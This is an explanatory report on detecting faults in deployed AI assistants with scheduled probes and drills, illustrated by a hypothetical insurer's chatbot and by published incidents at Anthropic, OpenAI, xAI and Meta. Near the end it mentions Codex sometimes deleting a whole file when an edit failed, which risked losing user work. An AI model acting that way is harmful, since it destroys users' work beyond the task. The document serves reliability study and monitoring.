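| A and B pass | A and B fail | Both arrive | The known-healthy target is down |
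| B passes, nothing from A | B passes, nothing from A | Only B's arrives | Server A has stopped |
| Nothing from either | Nothing from either | Neither arrives | Both servers have stopped or lost their connections, and the assistant's state is unknown |

These are only the likeliest explanations. Cloudflare's status page failed by coincidence, and two unrelated faults could also produce a misleading row here.

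### Drills with an injected fault

The insurer can't know that an alarm will reach anyone until it has tested one. It can stage a fault without affecting customers by changing the record of a single test customer. If an employee sets that customer's water-damage excess to £100 and leaves the answer key at £350, the assistant will answer £100 and the probe should mark that answer wrong. The employee doesn't warn the engineer on duty, and records how long the engineer takes to respond.

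Detecting a complete outage can take only minutes. When a London zone of Google's cloud lost power in October 2026, automated monitoring and probers alerted Google's engineers within four minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Detecting wrong answers in a drill will probably take longer, because the program has to collect several failures before it raises an alarm.

Other drills should break the alarm system itself. The insurer can stop one server to see whether the missing heartbeat triggers a call, or block the paging company to check that the alert still arrives by the ordinary route. It can also ask an engineer to open the probe's results without using the company network. Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped it restart safely after its 2021 outage, but none had simulated losing the network that connected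 its data centres.

A drill should test what happens when a part gives wrong output, as well as when it stops. During an outage in October 2025, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS had designed the site to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data and the site locked out legitimate users. The insurer's equivalent would be a grader that keeps running but passes everything.

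A few successful drills are weak evidence that the alarm is reliable. If twelve monthly drills all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the alarm's failure rate is still 22%. A year of successful weekly drills would lower it to about 6%. A program can run the test-customer drill every week, and the more disruptive drills once a quarter and after any change to the alert route. Engineers should take the same first steps for every alarm, so that nobody ignores a real one thinking it is a drill.

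### What an alarm should trigger

Some alarms can wait until morning. Google suggests opening a ticket when a low error rate lasts more than an hour, and responding immediately when every request fails.

For most of the insurer's cases, the program should first respond to a failure by automatically resending the question four times in new sessions, twice from each server. A healthy assistant gets the burst-pipe case wrong 2% of the time, so it would fail three or more of the four repeats only about once in 32,000 such tests. Even if all four repeats pass, the original failure must still count towards the running total, because a fault that affects 16% of requests would let all four pass nearly half the time. If a reply reveals a neighbour's details, the program should page someone without waiting for a repeat.

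The page should contain the question, the reply, the expected answer and the signals from the table. It should also list recent changes. Google recommends tracking the versions of the program and its settings for this purpose. If 30 cases fail together, the engineer should get one page instead of 30. Google also recommends suppressing alerts about a service while one of its dependencies has an active alert, as long as normal alerts resume afterwards.

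If the fault began with a change the insurer made, the engineer can roll back that change. Cloudflare ended the worst of its outage by restoring an earlier version of the file. The insurer can restore its own code, instructions or search index, but it can return to an earlier version of the rented model only if the owner still offers that version.

Otherwise, the insurer can switch to a fallback model. It should run the reference cases on that model regularly and keep a separate baseline, because an untested fallback might give worse answers than the faulty assistant. Switching routes can also remove protection. Some websites switched away from Cloudflare during its outage, and Krebs on Security (2025) reports that experts warned this may have exposed them to malicious traffic that Cloudflare normally blocks. Other sites couldn't switch at all. The insurer's simplest fallback is to show the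 excess on the website directly from the policy database, or give customers a phone number, without using a model.

### Why one failed probe should not shut the assistant down

If the probe can shut the assistant off without waiting for an engineer, a false alarm will cause an outage. The burst-pipe case runs 144 times a day and fails 2% of the time by chance. If each failure switched the assistant off until the next probe passed ten minutes later, customers would lose a healthy assistant about three times a day, for half an hour in total. An out-of-date answer key would be worse, because it would keep the assistant off until somebody corrected the key.

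In October 2025, automatic health checks made an AWS outage worse. AWS uses load balancers to spread requests among servers, and a separate system removes any part that fails a health check. During the outage, AWS put new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment failed some checks, passed the next ones, and kept moving in and out of service. The extra work overloaded the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity and left some applications without enough to handle their traffic. Engineers fixed this by switching off the automatic removal, almost three hours after their monitoring detected the problem.

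The same thing could happen to the insurer on a smaller scale. Suppose ten servers run its assistant, each at 80% of capacity, and a faulty check removes three. The other seven would need to run at 114%. They would slow down and start failing checks, and the program would remove them too. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. The insurer could similarly limit its program to removing one server at a time and require a person's approval to remove more.

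If the probe stops reporting, the insurer should page an engineer and leave the assistant running. Google plans a similar change after its June 2025 outage, so that its services can still handle requests when the authorisation check breaks. A narrow automatic action may still be worthwhile for the most serious faults. For example, if both servers detect that the assistant reveals other customers' details, the program could block questions about individual policies and still allow general ones.

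### Who should run the probe

A probe and its target can share an operator as well as a data centre. The insurer that operates the assistant can run the probe itself or leave it to a third party such as an auditor. A customer could also run one, such as a broker who uses the assistant on behalf of many policyholders.

| Who runs it | Access | Incentives | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Test accounts, logs and advance notice of changes | Wants to fix faults early, but also wants good results | Can publish everything, or nothing |
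| Customer | Its own accounts and policies, but no logs | Wants correct answers to its own questions, with little reason to test anyone else's | Depends on its contract |
| Third party | Whatever the public can use or the operator allows | Has no stake in a pass unless the operator pays it, but may gain attention by finding faults | Greatest if it needs no permission, and otherwise depends on its contract |

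Operators can explain failures that outsiders can only detect. Nobody outside Facebook could have learned from failed requests alone that a maintenance command caused the outage. Chauvin and colleagues suspected changes based on log probabilities, but no company confirmed them. Operators can also omit what they prefer not to discuss, which is one reason the cause of the September 2026 overlap remains unclear.

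Outsiders can check operators' accounts by taking their own measurements. ThousandEyes measured the S3 outage independently and found a complete failure from 9:40 a.m. to 12:36 p.m. AWS's report puts the start at 9:37 and the first recovery at 12:26, so the two agree to within ten minutes. This agreement is only about whether S3 responded. To check whether an assistant's answers are correct, an outsider also needs an answer key and, for questions about individual policies, test accounts from the insurer.

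The insurer can divide the work between its own staff and an outside auditor. The staff can run the main probe, since they can read the logs and repair the assistant, but they should report to a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the results. The auditor can run a smaller set of cases that the insurer's engineers never see. The contract should state what the auditor may publish and how long the insurer may delay publication, because the two sides will find these terms harder to agree on after a failure.

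## What probes would have caught in real failures

AI companies have published accounts of several failures in their live services, some with enough detail to estimate what an external probe would have detected. None of the accounts includes a test of such a probe, so the verdicts and detection times here are inferences from the published dates, traffic shares and symptoms. These inferences are for a probe like the insurer's, which sends one short question every five minutes in a new session and fails about 1% of the time by chance.

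The result depends heavily on where the probe sends its question. A probe can query the model directly through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, or go through a product such as a coding agent. It can also hold a long session in the product, with many messages and pauses.

### Anthropic, August to September 2025

Three faults made Claude's answers worse in the summer of 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The longest began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing raised the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

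The fault affected some users much more than these percentages suggest, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous message. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault in under 1% of requests can reach that many people because they start many sessions. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who starts 45 independent sessions has a 30% chance of encountering the fault.

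The burst-pipe question is short, so an insurer renting Sonnet 4 could have had it sent to the wrong servers. In the 24 days before the load-balancing change, the insurer's probe would have sent about 6,900 questions, and about 55 would have been misrouted. If all 55 had failed, they would have stood out against 69 chance failures, and the CUSUM chart would have raised an alarm around 20 August. But Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If only one misrouted question in ten had failed, the probe would have recorded five or six extra failures, too few to notice. Log probability tracking would have had a similar difficulty, because it also tests only the servers that its requests reach.

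A probe would have had a better chance of catching the fault after 29 August. If 16% of questions were misrouted and all of those failed, the chart would raise an alarm in about two hours. But 16% was the rate in the worst hour, and Anthropic hasn't published the rates for the others. An alarm on 30 or 31 August, several days before the fix, is plausible only if misrouting usually led to wrong answers.

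How long a probe took to reach the wrong servers would also have depended on the insurer's choice of supplier. On Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to the same models, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests. A probe there would have needed nearly six days for a 95% chance of sending at least one question to the wrong servers. On Google's Vertex AI, misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so a probe would have needed more than seven years for the same chance.

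The next fault, which began on 25 August, was easier to recognise. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to tokens that almost never belong in the reply, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The burst-pipe rule would have passed a reply that gave £350 and then switched to Thai, because it checks only the sums. The insurer would have needed another rule that rejects letters from other alphabets. A healthy assistant almost never writes Thai to a customer who asks in English, so a single such reply would justify an alarm. Over the nine days that the fault affected Sonnet 4, the probe would have had a 95% chance of catching a corrupted reply if at least one in about 860 was corrupted. Anthropic hasn't published the real rate.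 Since the rule needs no answer key, the insurer could also apply it to every real reply, which would detect the fault much faster than probing.

The remaining fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. It removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing that new code had solved the problem. The removal exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With some combinations of batch size and model setup, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong tokens. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

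A live probe is better suited to catching this fault than a test on an idle machine, because its question shares a batch with real customers' requests. Probes spread over day and night would have run in batches of many sizes. Without a failure rate, we can't estimate how soon a probe would have failed. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there as a precaution.

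Users noticed the trouble first and began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation until later in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, described two of the faults on 9 September and marked the incident as over on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks failed. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which didn't capture what users were reporting. The faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

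Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", which amounts to probing its own service. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. Both are necessary, because a test that misrouted requests usually pass will miss most of them however often it runs.

### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after launching a new model for it on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small problems and no single large one. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that had produced it, and then sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

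OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines gave slightly weaker results, and removed them. An outside probe would almost certainly have missed this. Suppose accuracy was normally 95% but three points lower on the older machines, which handled a fifth of requests. Overall accuracy would then fall to 94.4%, and detecting that drop would take about 22,000 answers in each period, or two and a half months of probing. OpenAI could test each type of machine separately, so it would have needed only about 1,060 answers per type. If the older machines were already in use when the baseline began, an outsider would have had no drop to detect.

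Codex also sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an explanation of code starts in English and ends in Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A probe with the alphabet rule would have needed at least 1,200 sessions, or just over four days, to have a 95% chance of encountering it, and probably more, because a short probe session contains less text than a coding session.

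Compaction caused a different kind of problem in Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that results get worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. A probe that repeated the same long session every day might have shown no change, because the decline came partly from more sessions reaching compaction. A probe has to compare long sessions with short ones to detect the drop in quality.

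OpenAI also found that its software had started adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that they were harmless. A sensitive change test might have flagged them.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

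| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning before each answer |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so a probe that sent its questions directly to the model would have passed throughout, even while users of the product were getting worse answers.

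Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the program, and its own tests had shown only slightly worse results. A probe of the product would probably have detected the change from token counts within a day. In LiveNerf's later test on Opus 5.5, going from high to medium effort cut tokens by 26%. A cut of that size would be detectable against a long baseline after about 120 replies, or ten hours of probing, even if the standard deviation of reply length equalled the average. But the probe would have had to install updates and accept the default settings, as most users do. A test like LiveNerf, which uses a fixed version of the program, would probably have missed the change.

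Catching the idle-session bug would have required a more elaborate probe. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can refer back to its reasons for an edit. To make sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug caused the program to delete it again at every later turn. Anthropic missed the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use, and took more than a week to find the cause.

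A probe would catch this bug only if it paused for over an hour and then continued for several turns. The insurer's two-message burst-pipe case would still pass with a 70-minute break between the messages, because the bug deleted only the model's reasoning and left the messages in place. A better case would ask a coding agent to find an error by ruling out several explanations, pause, and then ask for related repairs. The case fails if the agent goes back to explanations it has already ruled out. Running the same session without the pause would show whether the pause caused the failure. The designer wouldn't know about the one-hour limit in advance, so the pauses should vary, perhaps from ten minutes to a whole night.

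Each deletion also forced the service to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. A probe that recorded usage after every turn might have detected the bug in its first affected session, without grading any outputs.

Even this probe could have missed the bug for a while. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic missed it even when testing versions meant for the public. If one probe session in ten had exposed the bug, the probe would have needed 29 sessions for a 95% chance of detecting it. Starting a new session every hour, that would have taken just over a day.

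Long sessions are worth probing because how a system handles earlier reasoning can greatly affect its results. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes GPT-5.6 Sol working through a series of puzzles. When the harness kept earlier reasoning and used compaction, the model scored roughly three times as high and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The instruction to write shorter replies limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. If the insurer's pass rate had fallen three points from 95%, confirming the drop would have taken nearly four days, about as long as the instruction was in use.

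Probes would have detected a change in reply length within hours, but Anthropic wanted shorter replies, so this alone would not have shown a fault. Anthropic also released the wordier Opus 4.7 on the same day, which would have made the lengths harder to interpret for anyone who switched to it. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

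### Grok's altered instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the instructions for the company's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics and reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said it had bypassed the company's review process.

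A probe with a narrow grader could have missed this failure. SpaceDaily describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok briefly answered about HBO, then began discussing South Africa. A rule that checked only for the correct number might have passed that reply. A length limit, or a judge asked whether the reply raised an unrelated subject, would have failed it. The share of affected replies is unknown. If it was half, a probe that asked five questions would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one affected reply, so it would probably have raised an alarm before four in the morning.

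The probe would have had to reach Grok through X, because xAI said the change was to the instructions for its reply bot there. Test cases sent directly to the model would probably have passed. Sending them as ordinary posts would also have made them public, so other users could have copied them.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and tighten its reviews. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised a team on duty around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

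Less than two months later, an update on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time brought back old instructions through another part of Grok's code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It removed instructions one at a time and traced the behaviour to a set of lines, including ones that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear giving offence.

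A probe that asked only a neutral question might have passed for hours, since those instructions made Grok imitate the conversation around it. The probe would have needed a test case that put an ordinary question beneath a hateful post and failed any reply that joined in the hate. Someone would have had to foresee the danger to write such a case, but running it every five minutes could well have raised an alarm during the night, several hours before xAI noticed.

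### GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a user complained that the model's reasoning budget had fallen severely since release. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* quotes the complaint and a reply from Tibo, who also reported on the Codex investigation. Tibo said OpenAI had changed the reasoning effort in experiments to find out why customers were using more of their allowance than intended, and had since reversed the change. Tibo thus confirmed the change but not that it was severe, and denied that OpenAI had weakened the model.

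Token counts would again be the best signal, provided the probe's account was in the experiment. If OpenAI had included 10% of accounts, a probe with one account would have had a 10% chance of being included, however many questions it sent. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one was included would have been 99.5%. But only about five of the 50 would have changed, and a 26% fall in tokens on those five would have lowered the overall average by less than 3%, so the program would have to compare each account with its own baseline.

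### Chips that compute wrongly

Hardware can also cause faults. A defective chip may return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Meta, describes checking for such chips with known-answer tests, like those that encryption devices run when they power up. These tests can miss a defective chip because it may go wrong only on particular data.

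Meta (2022) compared two ways of running these tests across its data centres:

| | Tests during maintenance | Tests beside live work |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one test | Minutes | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Time to find the 70% of faults that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |
| Faults that only this method found | 23% | 7% |

Meta's short live tests found faults sooner because they reached every machine much more often. Its long maintenance tests found more faults that the other kind missed, probably because they could stress a chip harder. Meta (2025) reports that by July 2025 the maintenance tests covered all its machines every 45 to 60 days, while the live tests did so within days. An AI service has a similar choice between running a few quick cases every five minutes and a long set once a week, and Meta's results favour using both.

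Known-answer tests miss many defective machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports how Google found defective machines of one server type. Tests before deployment found 12% of them, and later tests found 29%. Suspicious events and other known warning signs revealed another 49%, and checks built into important software revealed the last 10%. The order affects these shares, because each method could find only what the earlier ones had missed.

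Errors can be rare even on a defective chip. Mitra and colleagues tested processors known to cause silent corruption and measured a median of about one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking (820,000 per billion hours). If errors came at random at that rate, such a chip would pass a one-hour test more than 99.9% of the time.

An outside probe would have almost no chance of detecting such a chip. If each copy of a model runs on 32 chips and one chip in 1,000 is faulty, roughly the rate Meta gives for silent faults, about 3% of copies would include a faulty chip. Faulty AI chips made a median of about one error every 1,090 hours, so a two-second probe would encounter an error about once in 60 million tries, or once in 600 years at 288 probes a day. A chip that corrupted every answer would be much easier to find, because the probes would have a 95% chance of reaching it within eight hours.

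### Which probe finds which fault

The table shows whether each of the three kinds of probe would have caught these failures. The verdicts are inferences, and a "yes" holds only if the probe has a suitable grader.

| Fault | Single request to the model | Single request to the product | Long session in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Unlikely at 0.8%; within hours at 16% if most affected answers fail | Same | Fewer chances to meet it, but clearer signs once it does |
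| Foreign text in replies | Yes for Claude; unclear for Codex | Yes, within days if common enough | Yes, with more text to check |
| Compiler fault that depends on batch size | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Slightly weaker older hardware | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Lower default effort in the product | No | Yes, within a day from token counts | Yes |
| Reasoning lost after an idle hour | No | No | Yes, with a long enough pause |
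| Weak results after repeated compaction | No | No | Yes, if compared with short sessions |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | No | Length within hours; accuracy in days | Same, with fewer sessions to compare |
| Grok's off-topic remarks, May 2025 | Probably not | Yes, probably within an hour | Yes |
| Grok's hateful replies, July 2025 | Probably not | Yes, if the question follows a hateful post | Same |
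| Effort experiment on some accounts | Unclear | Only from an included account | Only from an included account |
| Chip that makes rare errors | No | No | No |

All three probes can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. When Codex failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the whole file to rewrite it, and an interruption at that point could lose the file. Test cases in which every edit succeeds will never expose this fault, however often they run.

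Probes can also miss faults that affect only some users, even with many test accounts. Suppose the insurer once bought a smaller company and still keeps that company's customer records in an older format. If an update stops the assistant from reading the old format, those customers get wrong answers. The insurer created all its test accounts recently, in the new format, so every probe still passes.

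Harms that nobody has written a test case for are the hardest to catch. In February 2025, according to Newsday, an employee changed Grok's instructions so that it censored criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Test questions about history or mathematics would probably still have passed. The insurer's assistant could fail in the same way if it told customers with burst pipes that their excess is £350 and that claiming isn't worth the trouble. The burst-pipe case would pass every time because the sum is correct.
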